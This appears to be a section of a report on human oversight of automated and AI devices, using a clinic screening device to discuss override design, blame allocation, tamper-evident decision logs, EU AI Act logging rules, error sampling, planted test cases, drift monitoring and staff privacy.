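How much effort an override should take is harder to settle. If overriding is too easy, people do it by accident. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described unintentionally switching off Tesla's Autopilot while turning the wheel slightly to prove that their hands were on it. But people put up with outputs they doubt when overriding takes too much effort. If the nurse has to type a reason for every rejection but can accept a result with one tap, the extra work pushes her towards accepting. Asking for a reason can still be worthwhile, because overriding correct results can cancel out the benefit of the errors she catches.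 At about 53 overrides a month and 30 seconds each, typing the reasons would take her less than half an hour a month.

How hard a control is to operate should depend on the consequences of pressing it by mistake. Stopping a conveyor by accident wastes a few minutes, so one push should be enough. Restarting it with someone's hand inside could take off the hand, so a restart should need a separate deliberate act at the machine. An insulin pump should be easy to suspend, but it should resume by itself after a set time in case the wearer falls asleep.

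### Who has the last word

If a nurse and a specialist disagree, or a plant operator wants to bypass a limit set by head office, one of them must have the final say. The argument for the on-site user is that they have context the records lack and can act while the connection is down. If a central authority must approve each override, the on-site user can't override anything when the approver is unavailable.

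Those who favour central control reply that many on-site overrides are wrong. The fleet owner can compare fifty clinics and may know that nurses regularly distrust a result that later proves correct. Central limits also protect against tampering and supervisors who disable a safety stop to meet a production target. Local judgement is not necessarily fairer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and tended to put their company's interests first.

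Central approval of overrides could reduce the number of wrong results. At the rates assumed earlier, the nurse makes about 24 correct overrides and 29 false ones a month, leaving 45 wrong results. Suppose she had to telephone the specialist before each override, and the specialist approved 90 per cent of the correct ones and blocked 70 per cent of the false ones. The approved overrides would correct about 22 errors and introduce 9, leaving 27 wrong results. At ten minutes each, the calls would take nearly nine hours a month of each person's time. If approval had to wait for the monthly sync, most of the benefit would be lost.

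Central authorities also have their own interests. Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Such a rule prevents correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

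Much of the disagreement about who may override a device disappears if the answer depends on whether the override makes the device safer or less safe. An on-site user should be able to move the device to a safer state immediately, without permission, and explain afterwards. Loosening a safety limit, restarting after a serious fault or installing a different model can usually wait for someone with a wider view of the situation. In the clinic, the nurse could decide alone to refer a patient with a negative result, but would need a second opinion to send home a patient with a positive one. If she can't get that opinion because the telephone is down, the patient goes to hospital. This division works less well for the pump, because either too much or too little insulin can be dangerous. The wearer probably has to make the final decision, within fixed dose limits, because nobody else is awake.

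### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The authority to override a system is of little use if operators are afraid to exercise it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate because the system could turn out to have been right. A nurse who follows a device's wrong advice can blame the device, but if she rejects advice that was right, the mistake is hers alone. Her employer can reduce this fear by judging her on what she could have known at the time, and by examining cases where accepting the device's advice caused harm as closely as cases where overriding it did.

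The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The EDPS quotes Elish as saying that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is "something humans do not do well". Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

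*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) supports part of this argument, finding that people blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. The 737 MAX is a weaker example because, although some early commentary blamed the pilots, the investigations also found fault with the design, its certification and the training.

A Florida jury had to decide how to divide the blame for a crash between Tesla and a driver. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and allowed it to operate on roads it was not designed for.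 Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had settled separately. The result is a poor test of Elish's argument, because this driver was plainly inattentive and could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the jury did not accept that his negligence excused the manufacturer, so a company cannot count on a careless user to take all the blame.

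Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026. The fault percentages do not bind other courts, and a jury that heard about an attentive driver with three seconds to react might divide the fault very differently.

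## Checking decisions afterwards and testing the oversight

To work out afterwards whether a device or a person was at fault, reviewers need a record of what each did. That record is usually all a remote reviewer can see of the decision. Records also help an organisation find out whether its overseers catch errors, but only when combined with tests.

### What one decision record needs

Suppose a patient returns to the clinic with clear signs of disease three weeks after the screening device cleared her. The table shows what the specialist needs to reconstruct the decision.

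| Part of the record | What it helps the specialist determine |
|---|---|
| Case number, time and a counter that rises by one with each record | Whether any records are missing or out of order |
| The image, or a fingerprint of it | What the device analysed |
| Model version, threshold and calibration curve | Which software and settings produced the result |
| Output and confidence | Whether the device was wrong, and whether it should have called for a person |
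| What the screen showed, including warnings | Whether the nurse had the information she needed |
| What the nurse did, and when | Whether she opened the image before accepting the result |
| Sensor condition, operating mode and last sync | Whether a dirty lens or an outdated model contributed |

The log needs separate entries for the model's output and what the screen showed, because they can differ. If the model's confidence was 78 per cent but the screen showed only a green light, the nurse did not ignore a warning. The specialist can rebuild the screen from the version of the display software and the values it displayed, so the device does not have to store a screenshot.

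A record should also show when something expected did not happen. In prEN 18229-1, the European draft standard on logging, the definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. An alarm that nobody answers fits this definition, and it may be the most important entry in the log when a pump wearer is asleep.

### Storage, upload and tampering

A device that is often offline has to write its records locally and upload them at the next sync window. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends this method, known as store-and-forward, and advises security staff to have the stored logs digitally signed. The device should delete its own copy only after the server confirms receipt, because the connection may fail during the upload.

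Uploading the images takes almost all of the time. The clinic's 1,000 monthly records, at 2 kilobytes each, total 2 megabytes and upload in 16 seconds over a link of one megabit per second. The images, at 2 megabytes each, total 2 gigabytes and take almost four and a half hours over the same link.

The clinic can keep a year of images (24 gigabytes) on a memory card and upload only those the specialist needs: the 100 escalated cases, the cases in which the nurse overrode the device, and a random sample of the rest. If that comes to 200 images, the upload takes just under an hour. If the clinic discarded all the images, the specialist could not judge whether any result was right.

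A fingerprint cannot replace an image, because nobody can rebuild the image from it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so a matching hash shows that an image is the one the device analysed.

Hashes can also reveal changes to the log. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose someone edits record 400 to show that the nurse referred a patient she actually sent home. The edited record has a new hash, which no longer matches the one stored in record 401. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recalculate the hashes in every later record. The device can expose even that by sending its latest hash at each sync to the server, where nobody at the clinic can change it. With 32-byte hashes, the chain adds only 32 kilobytes a month.

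Someone with full control of an offline device could still rewrite every record made since the last sync, which may be a month of records. A secure chip that holds the signing key and counts its own signatures makes this harder. But no chain can show that a record was true when the device wrote it. If the nurse works under a colleague's login, the chain preserves a record with the colleague's name on it.

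### Article 12 and the draft logging standards

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), the logs must serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation. Article 12 does not specify a format for the logs. Articles 19 and 26 require them to be kept for at least six months.

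Remote biometric identification has more specific logging rules. The German engineering association VDE states in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the log of a camera that matches faces must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. An ordinary log can still serve as evidence, because investigators can check it against other sources. A Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a product that signs logs, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it without leaving a trace. Even so, a hash chain takes so little computation and storage that a manufacturer has few reasons to leave it out.

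Two standards are meant to provide the missing detail. Neither was final in early June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft, began on 28 May, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. They will then address the comments in the next version.

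The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, has reached its final draft. The German standards body DIN already calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but that does not prove it has been published. The European draft incorporates parts of the international one, so manufacturers will probably need both.

An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives user overrides as an example of an event to log. Where applicable, the manufacturer's documentation must also recommend how often someone should monitor relevant events, which could give the clinic the monitoring frequency that Article 14 leaves out. The documentation must also justify the accuracy of timestamps and specify what happens when the log's memory is full. This last requirement matters offline because the specialist loses records from the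 start of the month if the device overwrites its oldest ones, or from the end if it stops recording.

prEN 18229-1 links the retention period to the harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A disease that the device misses may take two years to cause symptoms, so the clinic might need its records for much longer than six months.

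The same draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to verify from the logs that a system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A device can meet that definition even if its overseer accepts every result without checking it.

### Sampling the cases that nobody escalated

The clinic's device answers 900 cases a month without referring them to a person, and 15 of those answers are wrong. The specialist can estimate the number of errors by reviewing a random sample of the answers.

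Suppose the specialist reviews 60 of the 900 and finds no errors. If a share p of the results is wrong, the chance of drawing n records without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that the clean sample does not rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 records it gives an upper limit of 5 per cent, so the 900 results could still contain about 45 errors. They actually contain 15, and a sample of 60 would include none of them about 35 per cent of the time.

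The specialist would have to review about 160 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 15 errors. At five minutes per record, this would take more than 13 hours. Accumulating smaller samples is easier. If the error rate stays the same, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that three monthly samples of 60 records will all contain no errors. However, a fault present from the first month will have affected patients for three months by the time the third sample is reviewed.

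These figures assume that the specialist recognises every error in the sample. If they recognise only 60 per cent of errors, finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of about 8 per cent.

A fleet owner can learn more from the same effort by pooling records across clinics. Ten records from each of fifty clinics make a sample of 500, which would contain about eight errors if every device performed like this one. That is enough for a rough estimate of the fleet's error rate, but ten records are too few to show that a particular clinic has a bad device.

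The sample also has to be random. If the nurse chose the records, she might avoid cases she felt unsure about. Instead, the server can draw the case numbers after the device has uploaded its records, then request the images for those cases. Since the records already contain the hashes, nobody at the clinic can substitute a clearer image without the specialist finding out.

### Override rates

A log shows how often the nurse overrides the device, so a manager may be tempted to use this figure as a measure of oversight. With the error rate e, catch rate h and false override rate f from the earlier calculation, the figure is

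override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

A low override rate may therefore mean that the device is good or that the nurse is inattentive. In the table, two invented clinics each make 1,000 decisions and have the same override rate.

| | Good device, attentive nurse | Poorer device, inattentive nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Device errors | 10 | 40 |
| Errors the nurse catches | 8 | 5 |
| Correct results she overrides | 2 | 5 |
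| Overrides in total | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong results after her review | 4 | 40 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a failing device or an overly suspicious nurse. Setting a target for the rate would make it even less useful, because staff could meet the target by overriding a few results at random. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the manager still has to find out whether the device or the nurse has changed.

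### Planted errors and second readings

A planted error is a test case whose output the organisation knows is wrong. If the organisation planted 20 errors at each clinic in the table, the attentive nurse would catch about 16 and the inattentive nurse two or three. Planted cases with correct outputs measure how often each nurse wrongly overrides the device.

Once h and f are known, the override rate also gives an estimate of the device's error rate:

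e = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

If the nurse catches 60 per cent of errors and overrides 3 per cent of correct results, an override rate of 5.3 per cent implies an error rate of about 4 per cent. One month is too short for a precise estimate. Chance alone could easily produce 39 or 67 overrides instead of 53, which would change the estimate to 1.6 or 6.5 per cent. The catch rate, h, is also uncertain, because someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate between 36 and 81 per cent.

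Airport security routinely uses planted errors, with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Some indirect evidence supports using them in AI oversight too. Most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI had failed, so asking overseers whether a device works is a poor substitute for testing the overseers. People searching images also miss fewer targets when targets are common, so planted errors might keep overseers more alert.

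The search experiment also suggests that if planted errors make errors more common, people may catch a larger share of them than in ordinary work, so the test would overstate how well the overseer performs. Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 real results would raise the share of wrong results from 4 to 5.9 per cent. Crude fakes may also be easier to spot than natural errors. Frequent tests may make the nurse suspicious, so that she overrides more correct results. Neither study tested planted errors on a deployed device, so the combined effect is unknown.

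An organisation can use the method only where it is safe. It suits the specialist's monthly list, because software can insert old cases with confirmed diagnoses and remove them before anything reaches a patient's record. The nurse has a patient in front of her, so a planted result would mean hiding the real one. She could instead work through a short test set between appointments, though she would know it was a test. Planting a wrong dose in a working insulin pump or a false hazard on a public road would be unsafe, so wearers and drivers need simulators.

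In an independent second reading, a second person judges images from real cases without seeing the device's output or the nurse's decision, since either could bias them. At the clinic with the good device, the second reader would nearly always agree with the results the nurse accepted. At the other clinic, the reader would find about 35 device errors among the 990 results the nurse there accepted.

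The main objection to second readings is the time they take. When 4 per cent of results are wrong, someone has to read 500 cases to find about 20 device errors, which takes nearly 42 hours at five minutes each. Reading only the 53 overrides takes less than four and a half hours and would show that 24 were right and 29 wrong, but it would miss every error the nurse accepted. The clinic could read all the overrides as well as the random sample. Second readers also make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the first, so a later diagnosis or a third person should settle disagreements.

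### Drift across a fleet

A device may deteriorate too slowly for the people beside it to notice, but comparing it with other devices can reveal the change. The Canadian guidance recommends building a baseline for each class of device and creating alerts for shifts in its outputs. It also recommends monitoring for gaps in connectivity and changes to a model's hash. A changed hash would show that the device is running a different model from the one the fleet owner approved.

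Suppose fifty similar clinics each normally have about 100 positive results a month, or 10 per cent of their total. A clinic's monthly count will usually fall between 81 and 119. But with fifty clinics, two or three will fall outside that range each month by chance, and investigating all of them would waste time. With limits of 72 and 128, there would be only about one false alarm every seven months across all fifty clinics, but the fleet owner would miss smaller changes. Clinics that serve different populations also need separate baselines.

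Comparing devices across the fleet helps to identify why positives have risen. A rise at one clinic suggests a dirty lens, a new lamp or different patients. A rise at every clinic that installed the latest update suggests that the model is the cause. If positives rise everywhere at once, the disease may have become more common.

A stable share of positives is only limited evidence that nothing is wrong, because the total stays the same if the device misses ten more diseased patients and wrongly flags ten more healthy ones. Output statistics therefore cannot replace sampling. They also arrive late, and a clinic that has stopped synchronising sends none, so the fleet owner should treat missing statistics as an alert. Someone has to receive these alerts and be able to act on them. In their radiology example, Gaube and colleagues assign drift monitoring to clinical safety officers as part of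 systemic oversight.

### Retraining on mistaken overrides

The nurse's overrides are unreliable training data, even though they look like corrections. Of her 53 monthly overrides, 29 replace a correct result with a wrong one. If a developer trained the model on her overrides alone, more than half of the labels would be wrong. The results she accepted also include 16 device errors, which would enter the training data as correct answers.

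Retraining the model on her decisions could also make the oversight look better than it is. As the model learns to reproduce her judgements, the override rate will fall even if no more patients get the right result. She and the device would then tend to miss the same errors.

The ISO/IEC draft warns that systems which keep learning need safeguards against harmful drift and erroneous data. For the clinic, one safeguard would be to use an override for training only after a confirmed diagnosis or an independent reading supports it. Another would be to test each new version of the model on a fixed set of cases that the nurse never labelled. Both take time, especially at a clinic that receives confirmed diagnoses once a month, but the delay does less harm than sending a worse model to fifty clinics.

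### Testing with users before release

Some problems are easier to find before the device reaches a clinic. In a usability test, people who resemble the future users do realistic tasks while observers record where they hesitate or make mistakes. Nurses could try to tell "negative" from "image too poor to judge", reject a result, stop the AI while wearing gloves, and find out when the device last synchronised.

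A difficulty that affects one user in ten has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of appearing at least once in a test with 15 participants. The chance is 41 per cent with five participants and 96 per cent with 30. A difficulty that affects one user in a hundred would appear in only 14 per cent of tests with 15 participants. Even if all 15 complete a task without trouble, the result is compatible with up to 18 per cent of users having difficulty, which is far too many for an emergency stop.

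These calculations assume that the participants resemble the users. A test with the manufacturer's own engineers could easily miss difficulties that nurses would have. People who oversee a device only occasionally also forget what they learned, so a manufacturer should bring participants back after several weeks and test whether they can still stop the device without further training.

Usability tests are less suited to measuring how well people catch rare errors. A participant who judges 25 results with a 4 per cent error rate will see about one error, and will probably pay more attention than usual because someone is watching.

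### The TRICORDER trial

People can manage a device in a short test and still stop using it at work. TRICORDER, the British trial of AI stethoscopes mentioned earlier, shows how much this can matter. The stethoscope's algorithms are designed to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease, and the trial involved 205 general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. Medcalf reports that doctors used the stethoscope for nearly 13,000 examinations over 12 months. If about half the practices had it, each used it only two or three times a week on average.

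The practices with the stethoscope recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure, and the practices with usual care recorded 1,984. The overall detection rates were similar, so the two groups presumably differed in size. Doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure, and three times as many irregular rhythms, among patients examined with the AI as among patients who were not.

This second comparison was not randomised, although the trial as a whole was. Doctors are more likely to examine the heart of a breathless patient, who is also more likely to have heart failure, so some of the difference would have appeared without any AI. The results are consistent with a tool that can detect disease but that people used too little to change the overall numbers.

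Some practices used the device less over time. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, attributes this to the extra steps the device added and its poor integration with electronic health records. A single usability session might have revealed the extra steps, but probably not that doctors would tire of them after some months. A monthly count of examinations with the device at each practice would have shown the decline.

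Medcalf does not specify whether the AI ran on the stethoscope, a phone or a remote server, so the trial is evidence about the uptake of diagnostic AI in general, not edge deployments specifically. Extra steps would discourage busy doctors wherever the AI ran.

### Privacy of patients and monitored staff

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contains sensitive information about the patient. The Canadian guidance recommends limiting the data that leave the device and anonymising or aggregating them where possible. The clinic could upload case numbers instead of names, and the list that links the two could stay on site. Once the specialist has drawn the monthly sample, the clinic could also delete images that nobody needs for treatment or review. But those images would help to explain the error if a missed disease came to light two years later, so how long to keep them depends on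 how long the harm takes to appear.

Deletion can conflict with tamper protection, since removing a record breaks an ordinary hash chain. One solution is to build the chain from the hash of each record's content, so that the clinic can delete the content and leave the hash in place. If the content is short, such as a date of birth, someone could recover it by trying every possible value until the hash matches. The device should therefore add a random number to the content before hashing it, and delete that number along with the content.

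The log also shows how fast the nurse works, when she pauses and how often she disagrees with the device, and the GDPR protects these data too. According to VDE, the international draft includes user IDs in the log only where privacy permits. Removing the nurse's name would do little to hide her identity in a clinic with one nurse. For face-matching cameras, the law requires a record of who verified each match, so these records cannot be anonymous.

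The clinic can limit what each person sees. The specialist needs the details of individual cases, while the manager may need only monthly totals. Staff should know in advance that the clinic plants errors and what will happen if they miss some, but not which cases contain them. If the nurse expects a reprimand for each override that proves wrong, she may stop overriding, which would weaken the oversight that the monitoring is meant to measure.

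The clinic cannot promise to ignore the results, because an overseer who accepts everything without looking leaves patients exposed to the device's errors. It would be fairer to agree with staff beforehand on a catch rate below which someone receives more training or less work. The agreement would also need to allow for the uncertainty of small tests, since a nurse who catches 10 of 20 planted errors may be no worse than one who catches 14.
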